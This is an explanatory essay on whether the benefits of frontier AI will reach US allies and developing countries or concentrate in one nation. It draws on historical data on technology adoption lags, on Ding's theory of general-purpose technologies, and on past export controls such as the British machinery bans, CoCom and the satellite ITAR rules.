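# Whether the benefits of advanced AI will spread to allies or concentrate in one country

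## What it would mean for AI's benefits to spread or concentrate

A few companies in the United States and China build the world's frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Most people live in other countries, and economists, governments and development agencies disagree about how much those countries will gain from the models in income, health, knowledge and security. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2025) observed that debates about AI usually focus on how to get the benefits while limiting the risks, and less often on who will win and who will lose.

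If a US company releases a model much better than anything before it, what a machine-tool maker in Germany, a hospital in South Korea or a ministry in Kenya gains depends on the kind of benefit. It helps to distinguish five: use of the model, profits and tax revenue, the capacity to build and host AI, military and cyber advantage, and knowledge of the risks. They can spread at different speeds, and a country can have one without the others.

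### Five kinds of benefit

Other countries benefit first by using the models, and this can happen quickly. If the company sells to Germany, the German firm's engineers can start writing control software with the new model within days, by sending requests over the internet to a data centre that may be in Virginia. The Korean hospital can use it to draft notes or give a second opinion on scans, once regulators and the hospital's own doctors agree. Kenya's judiciary already uses AI to assign more than 10,000 court cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped to shrink a large backlog, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. But a tool that works in one place may work badly in another. The same report describes a medical system that recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned its norms from data on high-income countries. People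 can also benefit without using a model themselves. For example, if US researchers find a drug with AI's help, patients in Seoul can take it.

How much the German firm would lose without the newest model depends on what else it could use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Many of those alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and run them. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but if a model stays on a company's own servers, the company or its government can end access at any time. The US government did this to foreign users of two models in June 2026 before it relented.

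Profits and tax revenue follow ownership more than use. The German firm pays a fee, which becomes income for the US developer, the company that hosts the model and the makers of the chips. If several sellers offer models of similar quality, competition holds the fee down and the firm keeps most of the value. If one seller has no close rival, it can charge nearly as much as the model is worth to the firm, and Germany might then gain little even if it used AI everywhere. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that countries that are home to the chips and the model companies can set tax rates on them, while other countries can't. Ownership does cross borders, so a Korean pension fund with US technology shares receives some of the profit. A company's profit is also not quite the same as its country's gain. Chesterman thinks the most important divide may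 be between public and private power, ahead of those between rich and poor countries or East and West.

Building and hosting AI takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models, as well as electricity, money and skilled people. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. *Token Taxes* borrows the terms "Compute North" for the countries that have such chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent them. South Korea falls between the two. Its companies are leading makers of the memory that AI chips need, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Korean government count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, but judges that the Korean models fall short of the best. Hosting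 capacity provides income and also insurance, since a country that can run an open-weight model at home can fall back on it if a foreign supplier stops service. It is probably the slowest of the five benefits to spread, because a data centre and its power supply take years to build, while a model can be downloaded in minutes or hours.

The same models also provide military and cyber advantage. A model that writes control software well can also search other people's software for flaws, and Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, does this so well that access to it has become an issue between allies. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington decides which members of NATO, the US-led military alliance, may use it. The tool for such decisions is often an export control, a legal limit on supplying a good, software or know-how to foreign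 countries or persons. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power can lock its models down without losing much if AI's main value is military. If the value is mainly economic, a lead helps only when the models spread through the economy, and ideally through allies' economies as well. But the same model has both uses, so a government that withholds it from foreign hackers may also take it away from the German engineers.

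Knowledge of AI's risks is also a benefit, though it is easy to overlook. A hospital needs to know how often a model misreads scans, and Kenya's government would want to know whether it could help someone attack the power grid. Segal notes that insight into models' strengths and weaknesses lies mostly inside the companies that build them. A country can get some of this insight without building frontier models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests them, often before their release. Most governments know much less. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. Chesterman cites a United Nations review of the most prominent international efforts at AI governance, which found that the seven rich countries of the G7 took part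 in all of them and more than a hundred countries took part in none. Findings about risk are very easy to copy, but developers may have good reason to withhold some of them, because attackers could use the findings to learn what a model can do for them.

Governments and companies can also spread these benefits deliberately, which researchers call benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes three things a country could receive: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Each suits different aims. Cheap access would help the Kenyan ministry soon but might leave it dependent on the supplier. Money is the most flexible for the recipient but gives it no say in how the technology develops.

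### Absolute gains and relative position

"The benefits will concentrate in one country" can mean that other countries get nothing, or that they get something while one country gets far more. In an invented example of the second case, the world economy produces 100 units a year, with 25 in one country that builds frontier models, 45 in its allies and 30 everywhere else. Over twenty years, output grows to 3.6 times its original level in the leading country and by a fifth in each of the other two groups, while populations stay the same.

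| | Output at start | Output after 20 years | Growth per year | Share at start | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 25 | 90 | 6.6% | 25% | 50% |
| Allies | 45 | 54 | 0.9% | 45% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 30 | 36 | 0.9% | 30% | 20% |
| World | 100 | 180 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% |

If a country starts with a quarter of world output and multiplies its output by 3.6 while everyone else multiplies theirs by 1.2, every group gets richer and the leading country's share doubles. Its share doubles whenever its growth multiple is three times everyone else's, so it would also double if the leader multiplied its output by six and the others doubled theirs. But the average Kenyan would then be twice as rich as at the start, instead of a fifth richer. Finding out both whether the benefits reached Kenya and whether Kenya lost ground therefore requires statistics on incomes as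 well as shares.

Whether absolute or relative gains matter more depends on the benefit. A patient in Seoul who gets an earlier diagnosis is no worse off because American patients got one first. Military power, however, is mostly relative. The allies in the table begin with nearly twice the leading country's output and end with three-fifths of it, so the leader can outspend them on defence even if their own budgets grow. Bargaining power is relative too. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Tom Reed in an interview that a dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

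The table leaves out a worse case, in which some countries lose in absolute terms. Many poorer countries have grown by selling the work of lower-paid workers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz that AI may reverse this kind of growth. The World Bank already sees pressure on countries that depend on call centres and back-office services.

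### Which countries are at stake

Frontier countries are those whose companies build frontier models, currently the United States and China. A frontier country's allies are the countries with which it has defence treaties or close security ties. Most of the argument about allies concerns US allies, such as Germany and South Korea.

Both are also middle powers, a looser term. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) uses it for nations with "significant institutional and industrial capacity but without frontier AI development capability", in contrast to the least developed nations, which lack the working economies and bureaucracies that AI could transform. Lists of middle powers vary. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, while AI Frontiers names much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada. A few middle powers hold a piece of the supply chain that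 nobody else can replace. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* points out, for instance, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chip production requires.

Developing economies are low- and middle-income countries, such as Kenya and India, though India also belongs to another category. Their governments have little room in their budgets to invest in reaching the AI frontier. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* attributes this to already high public debt and argues that the opportunity lies in ordinary businesses adopting AI.

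China could be the country that pulls ahead. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* includes a scenario in which Chinese companies and state laboratories leapfrog their competitors while policymakers in the advanced democracies play down the signs. CFR credits China with some advantages: it generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work at Chinese organisations, compared with 32 percent at American ones. Its biggest shortage is of leading-edge chips. A Chinese lead might at first look different from abroad, because China's developers publish the weights of many strong models, so use could spread widely even as the lead grew. That practice may not last. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments were tightening control over frontier models and taking more interest in when companies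 release them and who may have access.

### Three positions

Much of the debate starts from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity and computing. Most of the economy uses such a technology, and it keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its inventor does not always gain the most from it, because much of the value comes from what users build around it. People disagree about what this means for AI.

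One view is that the benefits will spread because technologies leak and sellers compete. Clare and colleagues, who describe this view without adopting it, mention open models with hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries and fast-falling prices for access. Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026) describes China, India and the Gulf states all expanding what they offer to developing countries. On this view, a country can do well as a user of AI. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says in the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers".

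Those who expect concentration give two reasons. First, leads may compound, because the owners of the best AI can use it to build better AI and to earn the money for the next round of development. Leicht expects these owners to keep pulling further ahead while everyone else remains a customer, and Davidson and Sytsma have built economic models of how that could happen. Second, even if the technology is on sale to everyone, poorer countries may adopt it late and use it little because they lack electricity, internet connections and skills. The World Bank sees this as a danger if governments fail to act.

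Many foreign-policy analysts think the outcome depends on what governments allow and what other countries can bargain for. Winter-Levy and colleagues think much of the world relies on the whims of the US government for access to frontier AI. They advise middle powers to hold a part of the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also considers alignment with one of the two superpowers. The rivalry between the US and China may give countries in between bargaining power. *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, says Kazakhstan takes investment from both sides, but also calls its position very precarious.

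## How quickly earlier technologies spread between countries

Economists have measured how quickly ships, telephones, computers and other technologies reached different countries over the past two centuries. Most spread around the world, and newer ones arrived sooner after they were invented. But the income gap between rich and poor countries widened, largely because poorer countries used the technologies much less once they had them.

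### When a technology arrives, and how much a country uses it

A country's adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in that country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, counting from the year of invention, and found an average of 45 years. Lags varied greatly between countries. Their 2008 draft of the paper dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

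The two economists inferred these dates from the growth of each country's merchant fleet, not from records of its first ship. Use of a technology usually grows quickly from a small base and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep when another's is nearly flat probably started later. The method needs good data, and about a third of the estimates in the draft were too implausible or imprecise to use. Older technologies were often missing for poor countries, which probably makes those countries' lags look shorter than they were.

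Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They also estimated intensity of use, which is how widely a country uses a technology once it has arrived. In simplified form, they fitted this curve to each technology in each country:

log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

In this equation, t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The numbers b and c are the same for every country, but a and D vary. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower intensity of use moves it down.

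For example, suppose a technology invented in 1900 reached one country after 10 years and another after 50. In 1960 the early adopter has had it for 50 years and the late adopter for 10. The slope of the logarithm is one divided by the number of years, so the last term is rising five times as fast in the late adopter. The lag can be estimated from this difference in the shape of the curves. Many decades later the last term barely changes in either country, and any remaining gap comes from *a*, which measures intensity. The full version also removes the effect of income on demand, so a country doesn't score low just because it is poor and buys less of everything.

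Comin and Mestieri's averages for nine of the technologies are below. "Western" means 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western level = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
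| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The averages include Western countries, so they understate the gap in use between those countries and the rest. According to trend lines for the two groups, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, and a technology invented in 1983 reached them only three or four years later. But non-Western countries' intensity of use was 55 percent of the Western level for the 1820 technology and about 24 percent for the 1983 one.

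The trend in lags is much more consistent than the trend in use. Among non-Western countries, the year of invention explains about 40 percent of the variation in lags but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity of use. The gap in use may not have widened steadily, because the table shows that use of the telephone and the car is more unequal than use of the internet. It may instead have opened in one step, for technologies invented after about 1860. Comin and Mestieri considered this possibility but preferred a steady trend because it fits the data better, though their main result about incomes holds either way.

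In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo updated the data and added wind and solar power, electric vehicles and three generations of mobile networks. They found that developing economies are catching up in their use of technologies invented after 1990. However, the only such technologies in their data are the mobile networks, and those figures include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they are closer to a measure of arrival than of use. For the internet, where the data measure use better, the paper puts average intensity in developing economies at 44 percent of the level in advanced economies, about the same as the earlier estimate.

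Some fairly recent technologies also arrived slowly. The average lag was 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon solar cell in 1954, compared with two years for 4G networks. Generative AI spread quickly at first. The US share of worldwide traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70 percent at launch to about 25 percent within a month, according to Fink and colleagues. People in many countries therefore tried the services quickly, but traffic doesn't measure how much work companies there do with them.

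Latecomers tend to close the gap in any one technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries converged in their use of a typical technology by about 4 percent a year, which would close half of a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The paper also found that countries rank in much the same order across technologies. A country that was late with electricity was probably late with telephones too, and newer technologies had appeared by the time it caught up on both.

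### How incomes diverged

Income per person in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali in 1800 and is roughly 25 times today. The 1800 figure is uncertain because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole. Growing about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than another country is enough to widen an income gap fivefold in a little over two centuries.

A late start can cause part of such a gap even if the late country eventually gets every technology. Suppose two equally rich countries both grow by 0.2 percent a year before they industrialise and 2 percent a year afterwards, the rates Comin and Mestieri use for before and after the Industrial Revolution. One industrialises 40 years after the other. By then the first is twice as rich, and it stays twice as rich because both now grow at 2 percent.

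Adoption lags did much less economic harm when no country was growing quickly, because the income gap they create depends on how fast the leaders grow. In Comin and Mestieri's model, if the leaders grow at 0.2 percent a year, their income is only about 9 percent higher than that of a country 42.5 years behind. At 2 percent growth, the same lag makes the leaders 2.3 times as rich. At least one economist has used these historical lags to estimate the losses that could result from adopting AI late.

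A country that uses a technology at low intensity gets only part of the productivity gain. It may have had telephones for decades, for example, and still have too few for most businesses to rely on. If the gap in use between it and leading countries is wider with each new technology, its growth also falls behind.

Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth. The average income of Western countries was 1.9 times that of non-Western countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an increase in the ratio by a factor of about 3.9. In the model, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about three-quarters of the actual increase. In the published version, Comin and Mestieri (2018) attribute a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence to adoption lags and the twentieth-century divergence to intensity of use. If the gap in intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial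 level, the simulated income ratio would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

Poorer countries still gained a lot in absolute terms. Between 1820 and 2000, income per person rose almost fivefold in non-Western countries and 18.5-fold in Western ones. The historical record thus fits much better with everyone getting richer while the leaders pull ahead than with the followers getting nothing.

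It is harder to say how much of the divergence technology caused, because the measure of intensity picks up anything that holds back the use of a particular technology, such as a lack of roads for trucks, expensive credit, taxes, or an interest group that persuades the government to restrict a competitor. Comin and Mestieri don't claim to know why the gap in use grew. They found no sign that newer technologies need more capital, and they note that some obvious explanations don't fit the timing, since geography stayed the same and the quality of institutions converged. The growing gap in use is the most important factor in the twentieth-century data and the least understood, so it is risky to predict whether AI will repeat it.

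### Late adopters that caught up

Some countries caught up, including Japan, which began to industrialise rapidly after the Meiji Restoration replaced the shogun's government in the late 1860s. Before that, its technological gap with the West was large, and its lag in adopting steam and motor ships was similar to Latin America's. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan's lags were close to those of the rich countries now in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for other nineteenth-century technologies, and shorter than the OECD average for twentieth-century ones. Japan adopted blast oxygen steelmaking, for instance, five years sooner than other OECD countries.

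Japan's income per person rose from 42 percent of the OECD average in 1870 to 56 percent in 1920 and 126 percent in 1980. Most of the catching up therefore came well after Japan had begun to adopt new technologies promptly.

South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore made a similar change in the second half of the twentieth century. They had often taken longer than sub-Saharan African countries to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as OECD countries did. Their incomes grew by around 6 percent a year between 1960 and 1995. Latin American countries adopted the older technologies faster than average and the newer ones more slowly.

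These cases show that a country can move ahead of or behind others in adopting new technologies within a generation or two, but they don't show why. Faster adoption may have made these countries richer, but schooling, investment or a more capable government could have caused both. Comin and Hobijn leave the causes of adoption lags to other research. One possible cause, a broad supply of engineering skills, is central to an influential theory about competition between great powers.

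### Ding's argument about who gains from a general-purpose technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it most widely through its own economy, whether or not that country invented it. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, identifies this as the book's central claim. Ding thinks people pay too much attention to where inventions come from. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, or "leading sectors", and collecting the profits from being first.

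The evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable with Ding, discusses all three. In the first, Britain led mainly because mechanisation spread across many of its industries, and its dominance of textiles or steam engines mattered less. In the second, the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, and by applying basic chemical processes in many industries, even though Germany had the celebrated chemists. In the third, computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, including its service industries, than through Japan's, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Japan did not overtake the United States, although its companies dominated much of consumer electronics in the 1980s and many people expected it to.

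Ding attributes the differences to skill infrastructure, his term for the education and training that give many people the engineering knowledge to apply a new technology. Many people need this knowledge because a small elite of inventors cannot adapt the technology to every factory, office and farm. Examples include Britain's mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and later, computer science degrees in the United States. Ding's statistical comparison of a larger group of countries supports a link between software engineering skills and the spread of computers. He judged the United States better placed than China to build the skills needed for AI, even though China does well on research spending, publications and patents.

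If Ding is right, a German machine-tool industry full of good engineers could gain a great deal from an American AI model. His theory is less informative about Kenya, because all the countries in his historical cases were already among the six most powerful in the world, by a measure that combines the size of an economy with its efficiency. They could all train engineers and pay for new machinery, but some did it better than others. Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that most countries had a more basic problem using new technologies.

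Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, also criticise the theory itself because Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions make skill infrastructure effective. Someone applying the theory could therefore see that a technology spread in a country and conclude that its training must have been good. Ding concedes that the institutions took different forms in each period, but replies that they always served to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. This answer is reasonable for a historian, but less useful to a government that has to decide now which AI courses to fund and doesn't know which skills will still be scarce in ten years.

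Drezner similarly complains that people can reliably identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. He adds that the gains take decades to appear, longer than most politicians can plan for. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the following decade. Drezner also thinks the book covers too little politics, since people who lose out from the spread of a technology may try to stop it.

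The Japanese case is the most contested. Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch the United States, because its population was much smaller. He puts more weight on Japan's later unwillingness to reform its economy, which grew by only 0.97 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that the challenge was real, because in the first half of the 1990s Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's and its output per person peaked at around 85 percent. These numbers show that Japan was a serious competitor, but not that computers, rather than population or economic policy, explain why it fell back. It is hard to separate such causes with only three industrial revolutions to study.

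The chemical industry is probably Ding's best evidence that a country can invent a technology without gaining the most from it. The American lead in computing is weaker evidence, because the United States also invented much of the technology it spread.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

A new spindle or locomotive had to cross an ocean, and a country often needed track, fuel and mechanics before it could use one. Companies can deliver AI over an existing network, so a new model can be available in most countries within hours of its release. But two billion people have no internet access, according to an International Telecommunication Union figure cited in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). For people and firms already online, the adoption lag for a new model could be close to zero.

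Quick access to AI models may help other countries less than it seems to. By the time of the internet, the average lag between Western and other countries in adopting a new technology was already down to a few years, and most of the remaining gap was in how much they used it. A company in Nairobi that can reach a model today still has to pay for it, connect it to its records, train its staff and change how they work. AI might make some of this easier by supplying expertise that is scarce locally. For example, a technician could ask a model how to repair an unfamiliar pump, which is help that an imported steam engine could not give its owner. It is unclear whether this will be enough to change the historical pattern.

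A supplier can also switch AI off. A mill that had bought spindles could keep using them even if relations with the seller's country worsened, at least while it could get spare parts. Owners and governments that wanted to withhold a technology mostly had to stop it from getting out, as Britain tried to do by banning machinery exports. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a private example, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard medical practice within a decade.

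A cut-off like the US government's in June 2026 can come after other countries have begun to depend on an AI model. Measurements of adoption lags and intensity are little help in judging this risk, because they treat a technology's arrival as something that happens once. Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks in the spread of technology. Dependence could also keep use low without any cut-off, if firms are reluctant to rebuild their operations around a service they might lose. Firms using an open-weight model are less exposed because, as with the spindle, they can keep running a copy they already have.

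The third difference is that AI may speed up its own improvement. Steam engines and computers also helped people build better ones, but people still did most of the inventing. Comin and Mestieri assume that no country's use of technologies affects how quickly new ones appear. In their model, a country whose adoption lag and intensity of use stay constant therefore eventually grows as fast as the leaders. If a frontier country's AI did much of the research on its successors, new technologies could appear faster, and this might happen first in the country with the best models.

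When growth is fast, even a short lag could leave a country much poorer than the leader. If economies grow by 2 percent a year, a country five years ahead is about 10 percent richer than an otherwise identical follower, but at 10 percent a year it is about 60 percent richer.

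## When leading countries withheld technology

Governments have sometimes tried to slow other countries' adoption of new technology. Britain withheld textile machinery, the United States withheld atomic secrets and satellite parts, and the Western allies withheld computers. In 2021, the countries that could make or pay for COVID-19 vaccines kept most of the early doses. These barriers usually delayed other countries by months or years, and none was permanent. Some also hurt the country that imposed them, because its allies and customers found ways to manage without it.

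### British textile machinery

In 1719 Britain banned craftsmen from emigrating to rival countries, and Parliament later banned the export of many tools and machines. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, an article from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, some of these laws were a response to John Holker, an Englishman who worked for the French government. Holker collected English tools and samples and persuaded experienced workers to move to France.

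Workers were especially valuable because there were few reliable manuals. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had built working copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright patented the design. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began making textile machines in what is now Belgium in about 1799, and his family's firm grew into one of the largest engineering works in Europe.

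Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that summarises research by the historian David Jeremy. British customs officers were too few and too weak to stop them. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement". Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept the machinery ban until 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could legally go abroad to build a machine that a British manufacturer could not legally ship there. The ban probably hurt British manufacturers most, since they lost legal sales to foreign mills that got machines anyway.

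The ban probably caused only part of the 21-year delay in the United States. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy found that market forces and technical constraints also determined when American entrepreneurs adopted British machines. A spinning mill needed customers, power and mechanics, and a young country might have been slow to develop these even without the ban.

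### The atomic bomb

British and Canadian scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Britain expected the cooperation to continue after the war. But in August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with all other countries, including Britain and Canada, from 1 January 1947, according to the UK Defence Journal.

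Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, less than six years after the law took effect, and had a hydrogen bomb by 1958. On 3 July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange defence information on atomic energy, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes. The official break had lasted about eleven and a half years, but it was never complete. Congress loosened the law in 1954 for countries that had made significant nuclear advances of their own, and *Underground Testing* (2010), a history blog post by Automatic Ballpoint, argues that close cooperation continued informally throughout. In effect, Britain got American help after showing it could do much of the work alone.

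The law harmed the United States mainly by leading a close ally to spend scarce post-war money repeating American work. John Baylis, a scholar of British defence policy, reports that President Eisenhower and many American nuclear scientists and officials thought the law had been a mistake. There was a reasonable case for secrecy, though. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949.

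Canada lost the same access but chose not to build a nuclear bomb. A barrier can therefore look effective when the excluded country doesn't want the technology enough to pay to develop it itself.

### CoCom and Soviet computing

In November 1949 the United States and its European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to coordinate controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. It had 15 members by 1953, including Japan, and closed in 1994. CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A company could sell an embargoed item only if every member agreed to an exception.

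CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes CoCom's early strength to American aid. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion from the United States, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and European governments were pressing for a shorter embargo list. The number of embargoed items fell from 285 in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, though it later rose to around 150. The value of approved exceptions increased from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States made about half of the requests for exceptions, probably because its companies led the world in computers, even though it had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo.

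The allies kept quarrelling into the 1980s. Kellman's *The Crumbling Embargo?* describes Washington's failure to stop other countries from selling pipeline machinery to the Soviet Union as an embarrassing display of economic impotence. In the most notorious breach, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* contrasts the $17 million value of the Japanese machine tools with a $30 billion estimate of the damage. That estimate relied mainly on the exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet.

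Soviet computing stayed well behind American computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the American lead at anywhere from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies judged that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technologies and was not closing the gap.

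It is much harder to say how much of this gap CoCom caused. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite the controls, and often used it badly. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* cites Soviet documents leaked in 1981 indicating that about 70 percent of the items acquired in the West were under export controls. But Soviet engineers who had an advanced chip still had to work out how to manufacture one. Even American companies, with full access to the equipment and instructions, needed considerable time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories. Merton mentions a 1975 survey which found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Soviet agencies also competed for the same machines. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*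 describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

Many analysts think CoCom contributed less to the Soviet technology lag than the Soviet economic system did. A 1986 CIA report that Merton cites put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a factor. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) points out that the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 or after it tightened them again about ten years later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because controls on dual-use goods stayed in force during the relaxed period, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* notes, so nobody observed what would have happened without them.

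Others give CoCom more credit. Galeev and Sastry conclude that it worked for practical purposes, despite constant complaints about enforcement. Cappiello, in *Minding the Gap*, argues that Western controls and the Soviet policies adopted in response together widened the gap. In an earlier memo that supports a narrower version of this argument, the CIA credited CoCom and American controls with keeping the technology for producing computers out of Soviet hands. The agency expected that even with modern Western equipment and know-how, the Soviet Union might by 1975 manage only a copy of a computer that American manufacturers had mastered in 1964.

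The evidence suggests that CoCom slowed Soviet manufacturing more than it slowed Soviet access to individual machines. Export controls and the Soviet Union's difficulty in absorbing foreign technology also reinforced each other. A smuggled computer was less useful to a country that could not make its own, and learning to make computers was harder without Western equipment and engineers. An open economy with good factories would probably have gained much more from the same smuggled technology.

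The controls also cost American companies business, mostly with friendly countries. Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the direct cost to the US economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China $1.4 billion. The losses were concentrated in less sensitive goods, where the controls did least for security because other countries sold similar products. Finan considered the estimate conservative, partly because it left out long-term damage to relations with customers. Some customers bought elsewhere because the United States had stricter rules than its allies and tried to control what foreign buyers did with American products after the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that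 the National Academies panel, on a trip to Europe, heard repeatedly that companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States.

### Commercial satellites

US satellite makers lost business in a similar way after 1999. A congressional committee had concluded that the companies harmed national security by passing technical data to China, which launched some of their satellites. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. Exporters then needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite or its parts, even to a close ally.

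European companies could already build satellites, so they began replacing the American parts. The French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building "ITAR-free" communications satellites in 2002, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. In April 2005 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6. The US controls therefore kept some American technology away from Chinese launch sites, but China stayed in the launch business. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

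All the estimates agree that the American share fell, but they differ on how much:

| Source | Share before or around the change | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mowry | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| CSIS | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Merton | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

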